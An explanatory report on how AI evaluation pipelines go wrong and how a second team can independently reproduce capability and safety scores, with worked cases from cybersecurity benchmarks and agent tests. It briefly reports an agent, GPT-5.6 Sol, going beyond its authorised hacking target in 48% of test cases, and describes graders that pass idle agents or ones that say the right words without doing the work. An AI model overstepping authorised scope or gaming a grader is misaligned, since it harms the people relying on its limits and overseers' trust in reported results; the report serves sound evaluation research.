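# Independent reproduction of AI safety and capability evaluations by separately built pipelines

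## What an evaluation pipeline is and what it means to reproduce one

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and turns the model's output into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, outside testers produce their own, and both groups use them to judge what a model can do and what protections it needs. The evaluation pipeline is the software, including its settings, that does almost all the work between the task and the score. A mistake in the pipeline can change the score even when the model stays the same. A second team can look for such mistakes by writing its own pipeline, running it on the same model and investigating any differences in the results.

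### From a score back to a question

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, lists a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% of them right, and skilled outsiders with web access about 34%, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models. Each question is called an item. Here is an invented item, much easier than the real ones: "A sealed, rigid flask holds an ideal gas at 300 kelvin and 1 atmosphere. What is the pressure at 450 kelvin?" The options are (A) 0.67, (B) 1.0, (C) 1.5 and (D) 2.25 atmospheres, and the answer is C.

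The last step in producing the 96.0% was aggregation, which turns many verdicts of right or wrong into one number. With 198 items, the flask question would account for about half a percentage point. OpenAI reports the model's best score at any effort setting, which controls how much the model can reason, according to a note under its tables. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% and 96.1% for the same model at two high effort settings. If every item counts equally, the 96.3% has to be an average over repeated passes, because 190 right answers in a single pass make 95.96% and 191 make 96.46%. Taking the best of several noisy scores raises the result slightly, while averaging does not, so the OpenAI and Artificial Analysis figures measure slightly different quantities.

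Extraction and scoring came before that, when a grader decided whether each output counted as a success. For multiple-choice items, the grader is usually a text-matching rule that picks out a string such as "Answer: C" and compares the letter with the answer key. A model that correctly works out 1.5 atmospheres and then writes "so, the third option" may get no credit. The research group Epoch AI uses a strict rule like this, and an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% under it, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

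Generation is the stage in which the pipeline sends text to the model and stores the output. Its settings include the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the reasoning effort, the maximum output length, and what to do when a request fails. The company hosting the model is another setting, and Epoch AI found that it can noticeably change the score for models with downloadable weights.

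Generation starts from a prompt, the wording that surrounds the question. Epoch AI compared four public software libraries that run GPQA Diamond. One appends "Let's think step by step" and defaults to a temperature of 0. Two others require a last line in a fixed format and default to 0.5, and the fourth asks for the letter of the chosen option and defaults to 1.0. When it varied the prompt and temperature for one model, gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few items, Epoch AI could not distinguish this spread from chance.

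The first stage of an evaluation pipeline is choosing the items and writing down the correct answers. This stage is easy to forget because most evaluators use an existing set, but the set can change between runs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated two earlier models on only 477 of the 500 problems in a well-known coding test because of trouble with the infrastructure.

An agent evaluation has all five stages, with more components around the middle ones. Suppose the flask question becomes a task in which the model gets a terminal and a file of temperature and pressure readings, and has to write the pressure at 450 kelvin into a second file. The pipeline must then supply tools, an execution environment (the isolated computer where the commands run) and a budget of steps, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits together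 make up the harness.

The harness can affect a score more than any other part of the pipeline. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which agents work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that preserved the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface, and the other to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The environment and the token budget also affect scores. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced a gap in scores to a memory limit that killed programs during brief spikes in memory use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026)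 cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

### Capability and safety evaluations

Everything so far concerns capability, or what a model can do. Safety evaluations measure either what a model tends to do, called its propensity, or how well the safeguards around it hold against someone trying to get past them. The flask job can test both capability and propensity. If the answer is in a folder that the instructions declare off limits, a capability grader checks whether the right pressure ended up in the output file, while a propensity grader checks whether the model opened the folder. Both can work from the same transcript, the stored record of what the model received and did. A safeguard test needs a different item because the flask job involves nothing harmful for safeguards to block.

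Capability, safeguard and propensity results inform different decisions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards to see whether it could turn software flaws into working attacks, and found that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. The released version therefore refuses the more advanced attack work, and automatic monitors can halt a task. In a case like this, a capability result determines how much protection a model needs. Safeguard results help developers judge whether the protection is good enough, and propensity results help them judge how much freedom to give the model. In one OpenAI test, agents faced a hacking task that was difficult or impossible within the permitted limits. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cites such results as a reason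 to delegate tasks with more confidence.

Errors have different consequences in capability and propensity evaluations. If a pipeline understates capability, a dangerous model may look harmless. The most common defence is elicitation, which means drawing out the strongest performance a model can give. Propensity evaluations have a further problem, because the hoped-for result is zero failures, and a pipeline also returns zero when its grader has stopped detecting anything. Even with a working grader, a zero covers only the situations tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, in a note added six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

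### Five checks an outsider can make

The pipeline that posed the flask question could have a fault at any of its five stages. The answer key could wrongly mark B as correct. The prompt template could drop the third option. The output limit could cut off the model's reasoning before the answer. The scoring rule could take the first capital letter from A to D, which in "Answer: C" is the A of "Answer". The final average could leave unanswered items out of the total, so that failures to answer don't lower the score. Which of these faults an outsider can find depends on which parts of the pipeline the check replaces or inspects.

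In a **rerun**, somebody runs the original code again with all five stages unchanged, so any fault in the pipeline recurs. A rerun can still expose a result that depended on luck, or a published number that the published code does not produce. In an April 2026 study of 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, described in WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, analysts who had both the data and the code got at least approximately the published result for 91% of papers and exactly the published numbers for 77%.

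**Re-scoring** applies a different grader or counting rule to the stored outputs, without querying the model again. It would catch the misread letter and the faulty average. Because the items, prompts and outputs stay fixed, it cannot recover an answer the model never finished or an option the model never saw. It also cannot correct the wrong key unless the new grader uses a new one. Re-scoring takes few resources but can change a result greatly. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, came with filters that blocked many science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when a weaker model's answers replaced the blocked ones, and at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

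In a **code audit**, people who did not write the pipeline inspect its code, settings and transcripts. All five stages again stay as they were, but the inspection could reveal any of the five faults, including the wrong key. An auditor can still miss a line that looks right, or share the builder's mistaken idea of what the line should do. Faults outside the inspected material, such as those on a hosting company's servers, may leave no trace in it.

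**Independent reproduction** means that a second team measures the same thing on the same model, working from the specification (the written description of the evaluation) but writing its own code for prompting, generation, scoring and aggregation. Errors in the first pipeline, such as a dropped answer option, a generation limit that is too short, a misread answer letter or a faulty average, should then show up as disagreements unless the second team makes the same mistake. But both pipelines use the same model, items and specification. If the answer key wrongly marks B as correct, both reject the right answer and agree. Comparing the pipelines is not enough to reveal a shared error like this.

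Whether two pipelines are separate depends on where their code came from. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public implementation of the test, is based on OpenAI's published code, and Epoch AI built its version on Inspect Evals with light modifications. An error in OpenAI's code could therefore carry through to both. When Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own runs, it found no significant differences, which is decent evidence against large-scale inflation of scores. But with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison could detect only gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more, and it could not detect an error that both sides had inherited from the same code.

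When two pipelines produce different scores, the cause can be hard to identify. The reported score for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes the settings differed but could not determine which ones, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

The last check, **a different evaluation of the same claim**, keeps only the model and the claim fixed. Instead of asking about the flask, one might have the model predict pressures in a simulated laboratory. This avoids the wrong answer key and any flaw in the original specification, but it makes a disagreement hard to interpret. OpenAI worried that its models might have already seen the older software flaws in ExploitBench, one of its attack-writing tests, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored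 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new one. The drop could come from familiarity with the old flaws, harder items or some difference in the pipeline, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. They also don't show whether the 100% correctly measured what the original test was meant to measure.

The five checks are roughly ordered by strength. Four of them are ranked by how much of the original they replace. A rerun replaces nothing, re-scoring replaces the grader or the counting rule, an independent reproduction replaces all the code, and a different evaluation also replaces the items and the specification. The code audit replaces nothing, but it ranks above re-scoring because it can reveal faults from all five stages, including a wrong answer key that an independent reproduction will miss.

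### "Reproduce" and "replicate"

Other fields have names for these checks, but the names conflict. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces one usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data, and replicating it meant writing new software from the published description. Experimental scientists had long used "reproducibility" differently. In analytical chemistry, repeatability is the agreement among measurements that one person makes in quick succession with the same equipment, and reproducibility is the agreement among laboratories. Chemists relate the two with the formula s_R² = s_r² + s_L², where s_R² is the total variance across laboratories, s_r² is the variance within one laboratory, and s_L² is the variance that differences between laboratories add. The formula applies fairly well to evaluations,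 where reruns can be used to estimate s_r but not s_L, however many you make.

The ACM, the main professional society for computing, has reversed its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication". Its earlier definitions reserved "reproducibility" for results that a different team obtained with materials it had developed independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the terms, so this is now called replication, and reproduction means getting the result with the original authors' materials. Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) found groups using the terms "in utter contradiction with each other". The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes three terms: reproduction uses the same data and the same analysis, robustness testing uses the same data and another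 reasonable analysis, and replication uses new data. A second evaluation pipeline doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it keeps the test items but collects new outputs.

From here on, "independent reproduction" has the meaning given above, which is close to how chemists use the term and to the ACM's old definition. This report uses "rerun" for running the original code again and doesn't use "replicate".

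### The question a second pipeline has to answer

Builders test their own pipeline before anyone builds a second one to check it, and current guidance asks for many such tests. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends running small trials before the full evaluation, reading transcripts of failed and odd runs, and checking results against published scores. In the flask example, a builder who read a handful of transcripts would probably notice the missing option and the broken-off reasoning within minutes. A second pipeline is therefore useful only for finding errors that such tests would miss.

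Finding those errors takes work and money. The second team has to write the software and, unlike somebody re-scoring stored outputs, pay for its own queries to the model. The queries are a modest expense for GPQA Diamond but may be a larger one for an agent evaluation. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the single run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Somebody then has to trace each disagreement to its cause, and some will turn out to be differences in settings rather than mistakes. How many errors does a second pipeline find that the first pipeline's own tests missed, and how much work and money does it take to find them?

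## Where evaluation pipelines go wrong and what their own tests catch

The flask pipeline's five faults, one for each stage, were invented, but real pipelines have faults of the same kinds. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks (published sets of items, most with their own scoring code) and found problems in every one.

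The benchmarks hold 48,662 scored items in 23 tasks, such as rating the severity of a software flaw or naming the group behind an attack. The team ran ten models on them: two proprietary models, four general models with downloadable weights and four models trained for security work. They reconstructed each pipeline from its documentation and released code, and noted where the two disagreed. They measured how a setting affected the scores wherever they could change it on its own.

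They sorted the problems into 15 failure modes and checked all eight benchmarks for each one, finding a problem in 34 of the 120 pairs of benchmark and failure mode. Every benchmark had at least two problems, and CTI-Bench had eight. "Failure mode" is used broadly here to mean any feature of a pipeline that can change a score without any change in the model. Many of the 34 are clear mistakes, but five are benchmarks made up almost entirely of recall questions or almost entirely of analysis questions, which limits what the score means but isn't really a bug.

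### How each stage produced a wrong number

**Items and answers.** To find wrong answer keys, the team selected the 1,140 items on which at least half of the models with a readable answer gave the same "wrong" one. An automated checker with access to authoritative security sources examined 998 of them and judged the key wrong in 238. One key gives 60 bytes as the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload, so a model that correctly answers 52 is marked wrong. The checker examined only suspicious items, so 238 in 998 is not the rate of wrong keys in the benchmarks. Human annotators reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46.

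The prompt of CyberMetric, a multiple-choice benchmark, ends with an instruction to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 repeatedly copied the X and scored 4.0%. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 items and scored 1.0%. The median score of the unaffected models was 91.9%. With a corrected prompt and otherwise standardised settings, Gemma-4 scored 95.2% and Foundation-Sec 85.2%.

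SecEval limits the model's output to five tokens. The service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The pipeline stored the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. Stray letters occasionally matched the answer key, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

RedSage-Bench stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contains a line break, so the pipeline cut it off before any answer appeared and it scored 0.0%. The team removed the stop, left enough room for the reasoning to finish, and stripped out the reasoning before scoring. Together, these changes raised the score to 85.9%.

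**Extraction and scoring.** RedSage-Bench computes three scores from the same outputs and doesn't designate any of them as official. The model Primus-Merged often gives the right letter and then continues in prose, so it scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

One CTI-Bench task asks for the standard code of the weakness behind a software flaw. Gemma-4 produced a readable code on 2 of 1,000 items, and both were right. The released pipeline divides correct answers by readable ones, so it reports 100.0%. Dividing by all items attempted gives 0.2%. This is the same averaging error as in the flask example, though Berriche and colleagues classify it as a scoring error. A severity-rating task in another benchmark, AthenaBench, also drops unreadable answers, which raised the scores of nine of the ten models. When the team counted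 those answers as maximally wrong, scores fell by a median of 55.9 points.

**Aggregation.** When a score is reported only as a percentage, it is easy to lose track of the scoring rule behind it. Under common conventions, Gemma-4 scores 70.9% on the weakness task and 78.3% on SecEval, but its reported scores of 100.0% and 9.5% could be misread as a 90.5-point gap in ability. On CTI-Bench's attacker-naming task, Llama-3.3 scores 44.0% if only the right group counts and 70.0% if related groups also earn credit.

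These are the worst cases, and the typical effect can be much smaller. Changing the extraction rule on RedSage-Bench moved Primus-Merged's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points.

### What happened to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models through a single pipeline of their own. The pipeline kept the items and answer keys and applied the same conventions for prompting, generation and scoring wherever the task allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings (1 means identical, 0 unrelated, −1 reversed) was 0.73 on CyberMetric, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions. All four security-trained models fell three to seven places on MMLU-CS.

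Chance in the choice of items doesn't explain this. The team resampled the items 5,000 times, and every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. They did not repeat the model runs, so they did not measure the effect of random variation in the models' outputs.

GPT-5.4 is the only model reported to have kept its rank on SecEval, and this looks like an artefact. The published rank changes of the other nine models are consistent only if GPT-5.4 started first, as it would have with its repaired score of 81.4%. With the 0.3% that the original pipeline produced, it started last and rose nine places, the largest move in the audit. The correlation for SecEval would then be about −0.5, and all ten models would have moved by three places or more.

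The new rankings also depend on choices that another evaluator could reasonably make differently. Berriche and colleagues, who call their pipeline a diagnostic tool, name four: letting a language model extract the answers, counting unreadable answers as wrong, giving no partial credit, and scoring written answers instead of the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. The last choice can change which of two models scores higher. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scores 45.7% on written answers and 86.6% on probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scores 85.9% and 59.2%. The grader, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ten models under test, but regrading with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict 99.6% of the time and nearly the same ranking. The team did not test whether its findings carry over to other subjects.

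### A grader that changed what it was grading

Unlike the eight question-and-answer benchmarks, agent evaluations have a further source of error because the grader works in the same environment as the agent. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a case from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests by changing records in a database. To determine the correct final state, the grader resets the database and carries out a reference solution in it, but never restores the agent's version.

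τ-bench's own software reads the verdict once and never looks at the database again, so it comes to no harm. Chen's harness scored each episode separately after the session had ended, and by then the database held the reference solution. Agents passed 94.3% of 4,320 episodes. Chen replayed their recorded actions on a clean database, and the figure fell to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 points across the four agents. It moved the apparent leader, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to third, although its original lead of 0.28 points had been well within the noise.

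Pipeline builders have six common tests for catching such faults themselves. Berriche and colleagues did not try these tests on the faults they found, but one can usually tell from how a fault works whether a given test would have exposed it.

### Small trial runs

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until the evaluators trust the set-up. The guide suggests using 2 to 5 items for manual experiments with prompts and settings, and advises keeping the full logs, including those of any model used as a grader.

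Reading a few transcripts can be enough to find a fault. If the fault affects a share p of the items, the chance of seeing it in n transcripts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Foundation-Sec's replies were blank on 98% of items, so two transcripts would almost certainly include a blank one. The same is true of GPT-5.4's error messages, Qwen3.6's empty answers and Gemma-4's unreadable codes.

Trial runs are much less likely to catch faults that affect only some items. Some SecEval items have several correct options but are worded as if the model should choose one. Models then often give a single letter and get no credit. This happened to Gemma-4 on 14% of all items, so five transcripts would include at least one case about 53% of the time. The reader would still have to notice that it was more than an ordinary wrong answer. To spot an error in the answer key, the reader has to know the subject better than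 whoever wrote the key.

A trial run also tests a pipeline only on the model used in that run. RedSage-Bench's line-break rule damaged the results of one model out of ten. SecEval dates from 2023, and an output limit of five tokens is enough for a model that replies with only a letter. Its builders could have read every transcript from such a model and found nothing wrong, which is a good reason to repeat the trial for each new model.

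For agents, *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends running trials in batches of five and checking whether the failures come from a hard task or an unfair one. It cites GPT-5, which tended to open files in a text editor it couldn't operate. Reading failures can also show that the grader is too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

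### Known correct solutions

Another test is to feed the pipeline a solution the builders know is correct and check that it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes an automatic solver for this purpose in its checklist for agent evaluations. The network's guide does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers to that checklist, among other documents.

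The known solution takes the place of the model, so the test usually skips the prompt and the generation settings. It would have missed the X in CyberMetric's prompt, the five-token limit and the line-break rule. It would also have missed the wrong packet length if the builder took the known answer from the key, though an expert who worked out the answer independently would have caught that error.

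Testing a scorer on answers known to be correct can catch overly strict scoring, but only if the builder varies the wording. RedSage-Bench's exact-match rule accepts "C", so the test would have needed an answer such as "C, because..." to expose the problem that removed almost all of Primus-Merged's score. To catch faulty averages, the builder needs a set of outputs that has a known score and includes unreadable answers. A thousand correct answers give 100% whether the pipeline divides by all answers or only the readable ones. Two correct answers and 998 blanks should give 0.2%, but CTI-Bench's rule, which divides by readable answers only, would have returned 100%.

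In agent evaluations, the reference solution takes one path through the environment, so running it may miss faults elsewhere. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) makes this point and lists faults that an agent could run into. In AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, the function for reserving a rental car leaves the end time out of the stored booking but includes it in the success message. A reference solution that never reserves a car can't reveal this. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) warns of reference solutions that just state the answer, such as one for an encryption task that already has the key. Such a solution shows that the grader accepts the right answer, but not that a model could have found it.

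### An agent that does nothing

The opposite test is to run an agent that does nothing and check that it fails. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the grader counts an unchanged database as the right outcome for those tasks. Scale AI's *verifier design for cua*, on grading agents that operate a computer, reports that blank templates or unedited files can score over 80% when the checks are weak.

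This test would have exposed Chen's fault at once. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check because the database already held the reference solution at scoring time.

Chen also measured how useful such tests are by planting seven kinds of defect in graders. A suite of eight checks caught 54 of the 57 planted cases in which the defective grader behaved differently from a sound one. Removing the check with an idle agent (which included an agent that said the right words without doing the work) caused the suite to miss more cases, spanning three kinds of defect. Removing the known correct solution made no difference, because other checks caught everything it caught. Only a check with an alternative spelling caught graders that reject correct answers in a different wording. Chen built all the defects, so these figures don't show how often the checks would catch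 an unknown one.

Few builders seem to test both that a correct solution passes and that doing nothing fails. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) require both tests for each of their 20 tasks on repairing live software systems, using a scripted repair as the correct solution. They compare their benchmark with twelve others on similar work and mark none of the twelve as doing both, but they give the same mark to benchmarks with no reported information on this.

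Testing with an idle model, one that returns only blanks, would have been less useful in the cybersecurity audit. Such a test reveals pipelines that give credit too easily, and most of the large faults took credit away. It would, however, have exposed the fault in CTI-Bench's average, because blank answers would make the pipeline divide zero by zero. The idle model's score is still useful for comparison, since it would have matched Qwen3.6's 0.0%.

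In a propensity evaluation that checks whether an agent opens a forbidden folder, an idle agent should get a perfect result because it never opens the folder. To check that the grader detects violations, the builder needs a scripted transcript in which the agent does open it.

### Counts of invalid responses

Berriche and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how many responses the pipeline could not read. Of the six tests, this one fits their findings best. It would have shown 998 unreadable answers out of 1,000 next to Gemma-4's 100.0%, 490 blanks for Foundation-Sec, and blanks for nearly every Qwen3.6 item. Most of GPT-5.4's error messages would also have counted as unreadable, since only a few contained a stray letter the pipeline could read, but a separate count of failed requests is safer.

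A count of unreadable answers misses cases where the pipeline extracts an answer from text that wasn't one. On a multiple-choice task in the SECURE benchmark, Primus-Merged wrote an explanation or repeated the list of options on 950 of 1,072 items. The extraction rule took the first option letter it found, which in a repeated list is A. The pipeline treated all of these responses as readable, and the model scored 11.4%, compared with 78.5% after standardisation. The count also misses single-letter answers to SecEval's multiple-answer items and correct answers marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, since both are readable.

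The count also doesn't show how to handle unreadable answers, which can come from refusals, broken software or model errors. Fu and colleagues set rules for these cases before their runs. They retry infrastructure failures, count timeouts as agent failures, and allow three retries after a refusal before counting it as a failure.

### Checking the grader against people

The network recommends comparing a model grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. Berriche and colleagues did this for the grader in their pipeline. People agreed with it on all 80 randomly chosen cases. It was right on 113 of 120 cases chosen to be hard, such as those where a simple text-matching rule had reached a different verdict.

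Zero errors in 80 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.7%, or up to about 18,000 errors across the audit's 486,620 verdicts. The hard cases came from a pool of about 52,000 verdicts, roughly a tenth of the total, so a random sample of 80 would include only eight or nine from that pool. People who check a grader will find more mistakes for the same effort if they look where two scoring rules disagree.

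A person reading outputs alongside verdicts would have caught the exact-match rule that rejected "C, because..." and the rule that picked A from a repeated list, but would have missed most of the other faults. The blank replies from Qwen3.6 and Foundation-Sec deserved no credit, so those verdicts were all correct. Both of Gemma-4's passes were also correct, and the error came in when the pipeline divided by two. A person marking against the answer key would also miss errors in the key.

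### Comparison with published scores

The network recommends comparing early results with published scores, mainly to guard against faults in how a provider serves the model. The comparison would also have flagged a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 or 0.0% for Qwen3.6.

Smaller faults would go undetected, especially with the small exploratory set that the network suggests for this comparison. With five items and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 18 percentage points. Even a full run can leave the cause of a discrepancy unknown, as happened to Epoch AI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

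Shared code weakens this test, as it did for GPQA Diamond. For example, CTI-Bench's released scoring rule gives 100.0% on Gemma-4's outputs whoever runs it. New or confidential evaluations, including many tests of dangerous capabilities, have no published score. Builders also look hard for a bug when the score surprises them and stop looking when it doesn't, so a bug that moves the score towards the expected value has a good chance of going unnoticed.

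### Why builders' tests share the builders' assumptions

Each of these tests compares the pipeline with a standard, and the builders supply most of the standards. They write the known solution, decide what counts as readable and instruct the people who check the grader. Whoever wrote CyberMetric's prompt knew that X stood for a letter and had no reason to test what happens when a model doesn't know this. Someone who pictures an answer as a single line will think it reasonable to stop at the first line break, and will also write a one-line known solution, which will pass.

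The problem is worse with graders, because the grader's code often defines success. Chen observes that every run uses the grader without testing it. Thorough tests of τ-bench's own software could still have missed the unrestored database, since nothing in that software looks at the database afterwards. The fault did its damage when somebody else's harness relied on an unwritten assumption. Chen's checks had a similar gap. One planted grader suppressed its own error messages, and the check for errors marked itself as not applicable.

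Documentation often leaves room for such assumptions. Berriche and colleagues looked up nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks. The documentation left 36 of the 72 undefined, and in 8 cases it conflicted with the released materials. For instance, CyberMetric's paper gives a temperature of 1.0, but the released code sets none. Primus-Merged scored 57.2% with the paper's settings and 17.2% at temperature 0, which is effectively what the code used. Someone doing a trial run at temperature 0 would see the model continuing the instructions instead of answering, but would have to check the paper to learn that it specifies a different temperature.

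A fault is most likely to go undetected by all six tests if it affects only some items, leaves readable answers and produces a believable score. The single letters on SecEval, the extra credit for related attackers and the wrong packet length all fit that description. A second team that made different assumptions might discover the first two, but it would copy the wrong packet length with the rest of the answer key.

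## Specifying the evaluation for a second team

A second team may expose the builders' assumptions or copy them, depending on what the builders hand over. If the specification fixes too little, the two pipelines measure different things, and their scores can differ even when neither contains a mistake. But the second team will copy the first team's mistakes if the specification fixes too much. If SecEval's builders had written "limit the output to five tokens" into a specification and a second team had followed it, both pipelines would have failed on every request to GPT-5.4.

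The first team should therefore specify whatever defines the measurement and leave the rest of the software to the second team. When it specifies a number, it should also give the reason. For example, if the specification had said "five tokens, which is enough for a letter", the second team would have known it could raise the limit to the 16 tokens that GPT-5.4's host requires without changing the test.

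### A short specification and the sentence it lacks

Suppose the flask job has grown into 200 similar tasks, each with a terminal, a file of readings and one pressure to work out. The first team sends over this specification:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How well the model does routine gas-law calculations at a terminal |
| Model | Version dated 1 October, on the developer's own servers, with the public product's safeguards |
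| Items | Tasks 1 to 200, version 1.2, with the correct pressures |
| Tools | A terminal with 4 gigabytes of memory and no internet access |
| Budget | 50,000 tokens per task, input and output counting equally; at the limit, the grader marks whatever is in the output file |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Scoring | Correct if the number in the output file is within 1% of the true pressure |
| Refusals and failed runs | A refusal is a wrong answer; after a server error, the pipeline tries again up to three times |
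| Aggregation | The percentage of answers that are correct |

Model A gets 150 tasks right and 30 wrong. On the other 20, its output file contains no readable number. The first team counts those 20 as wrong, because a user who needed a pressure didn't get one, and reports 150/200, or 75.0%. The second team reasons that a file without a number contains no answer to mark, so it leaves the 20 out and reports 150/180, or 83.3%. Neither team has made a programming error. Model B always writes a readable number and gets 156 right, which is 78.0% under both rules, so it ranks above model A in the first team's results and below it in the second team's.

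Adding the sentence "A file without a readable number is a wrong answer" would have prevented this. A more precise claim would have too. If the claim had been about the share of tasks that leave the user with a usable pressure, the second team could have worked out the denominator itself.

### What each field has to settle

The claim determines how much freedom the second team should have over prompts and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to judge all outputs by the same criteria, but to standardise how models produce them only as far as the purpose requires. If the claim is that one model beats another under the same conditions, both teams should use the same prompts. If the claim is about the most a model can do, results from a badly suited prompt are not very informative, so it makes more sense to fix the budget and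 leave the prompting to the second team. But a gap between the two scores may then reflect better elicitation rather than an error.

Even the answer format can change the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two ways that OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model o1 were tested on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols. OpenAI had the models choose a single answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had them identify every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The question sets also differed slightly. A second team given only the test's name could have concluded either that o3 improved on o1 or that it didn't.

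The specification needs to identify the model by its version and host as well as its product name. The network warns that hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example with a shorter context length (the amount of text the model can take in) or in a compressed form. Developers may not want to reveal much about versions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests an arbitrary identifier that is unique to each version and discloses nothing else. The teams also need to agree on which safeguards are active and whether anyone may try to get around them.

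The second team needs the exact list of items and its version number. It may also need a date, because some answers change over time. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and science (ISED), gives the example of a question about who the current prime minister is. The second team also needs the answer key for scoring, but it will inherit any errors in the key. A partial remedy is to withhold the key until a subject expert on the second team has answered a random sample of items.

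A description of the tools should cover what each one does, whether the agent has internet access, and how much memory and time its commands get. The first team could instead send its ready-made environment, which saves work but also passes on faults such as the one in AgentDojo's car-rental function.

An evaluation's budget needs a clearly defined unit. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, mentions a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. A team can't apply such a limit without knowing how much each type of token counts. If an output token counted five times as much as an input token, a run with 300,000 input and 50,000 output tokens would total 550,000 and exceed the limit. A team that counted all tokens equally would get 350,000 and let the run continue.

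A second team needs to know the rule for combining attempts into a score as well as the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on every attempt at every item and gets five independent attempts per item. Its expected score is 30% if the attempts are averaged, 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if one success is enough (pass@5), and 16% if most of the attempts have to succeed.

The second team should get the scoring criteria and write its own grader. If a second model does the grading, ISED recommends that evaluators disclose its version and prompt, which is good advice for a published report. In an independent reproduction, however, sharing the prompt will probably cause both pipelines to misjudge the same outputs, so it is better to send only the rubric, which describes what earns credit.

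Refusals, timeouts, server failures and unreadable answers each need their own rule, because the two teams might classify them differently under a single rule for "failed runs". Vals AI's two scores for Claude Fable 5 were very different only because refusals were treated differently.

The specification of how scores are aggregated covers the weights as well as the denominator. If a model scores 80% on one set of 150 items and 40% on another set of 50, its overall score is 70% when all items have equal weight and 60% when the two sets have equal weight.

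The first team should withhold its code, transcripts and score, along with any prompts that the claim doesn't require both teams to share. The second team decides which programming language to use, how its software reads answers and in what order to run the items.

### Written method or original code

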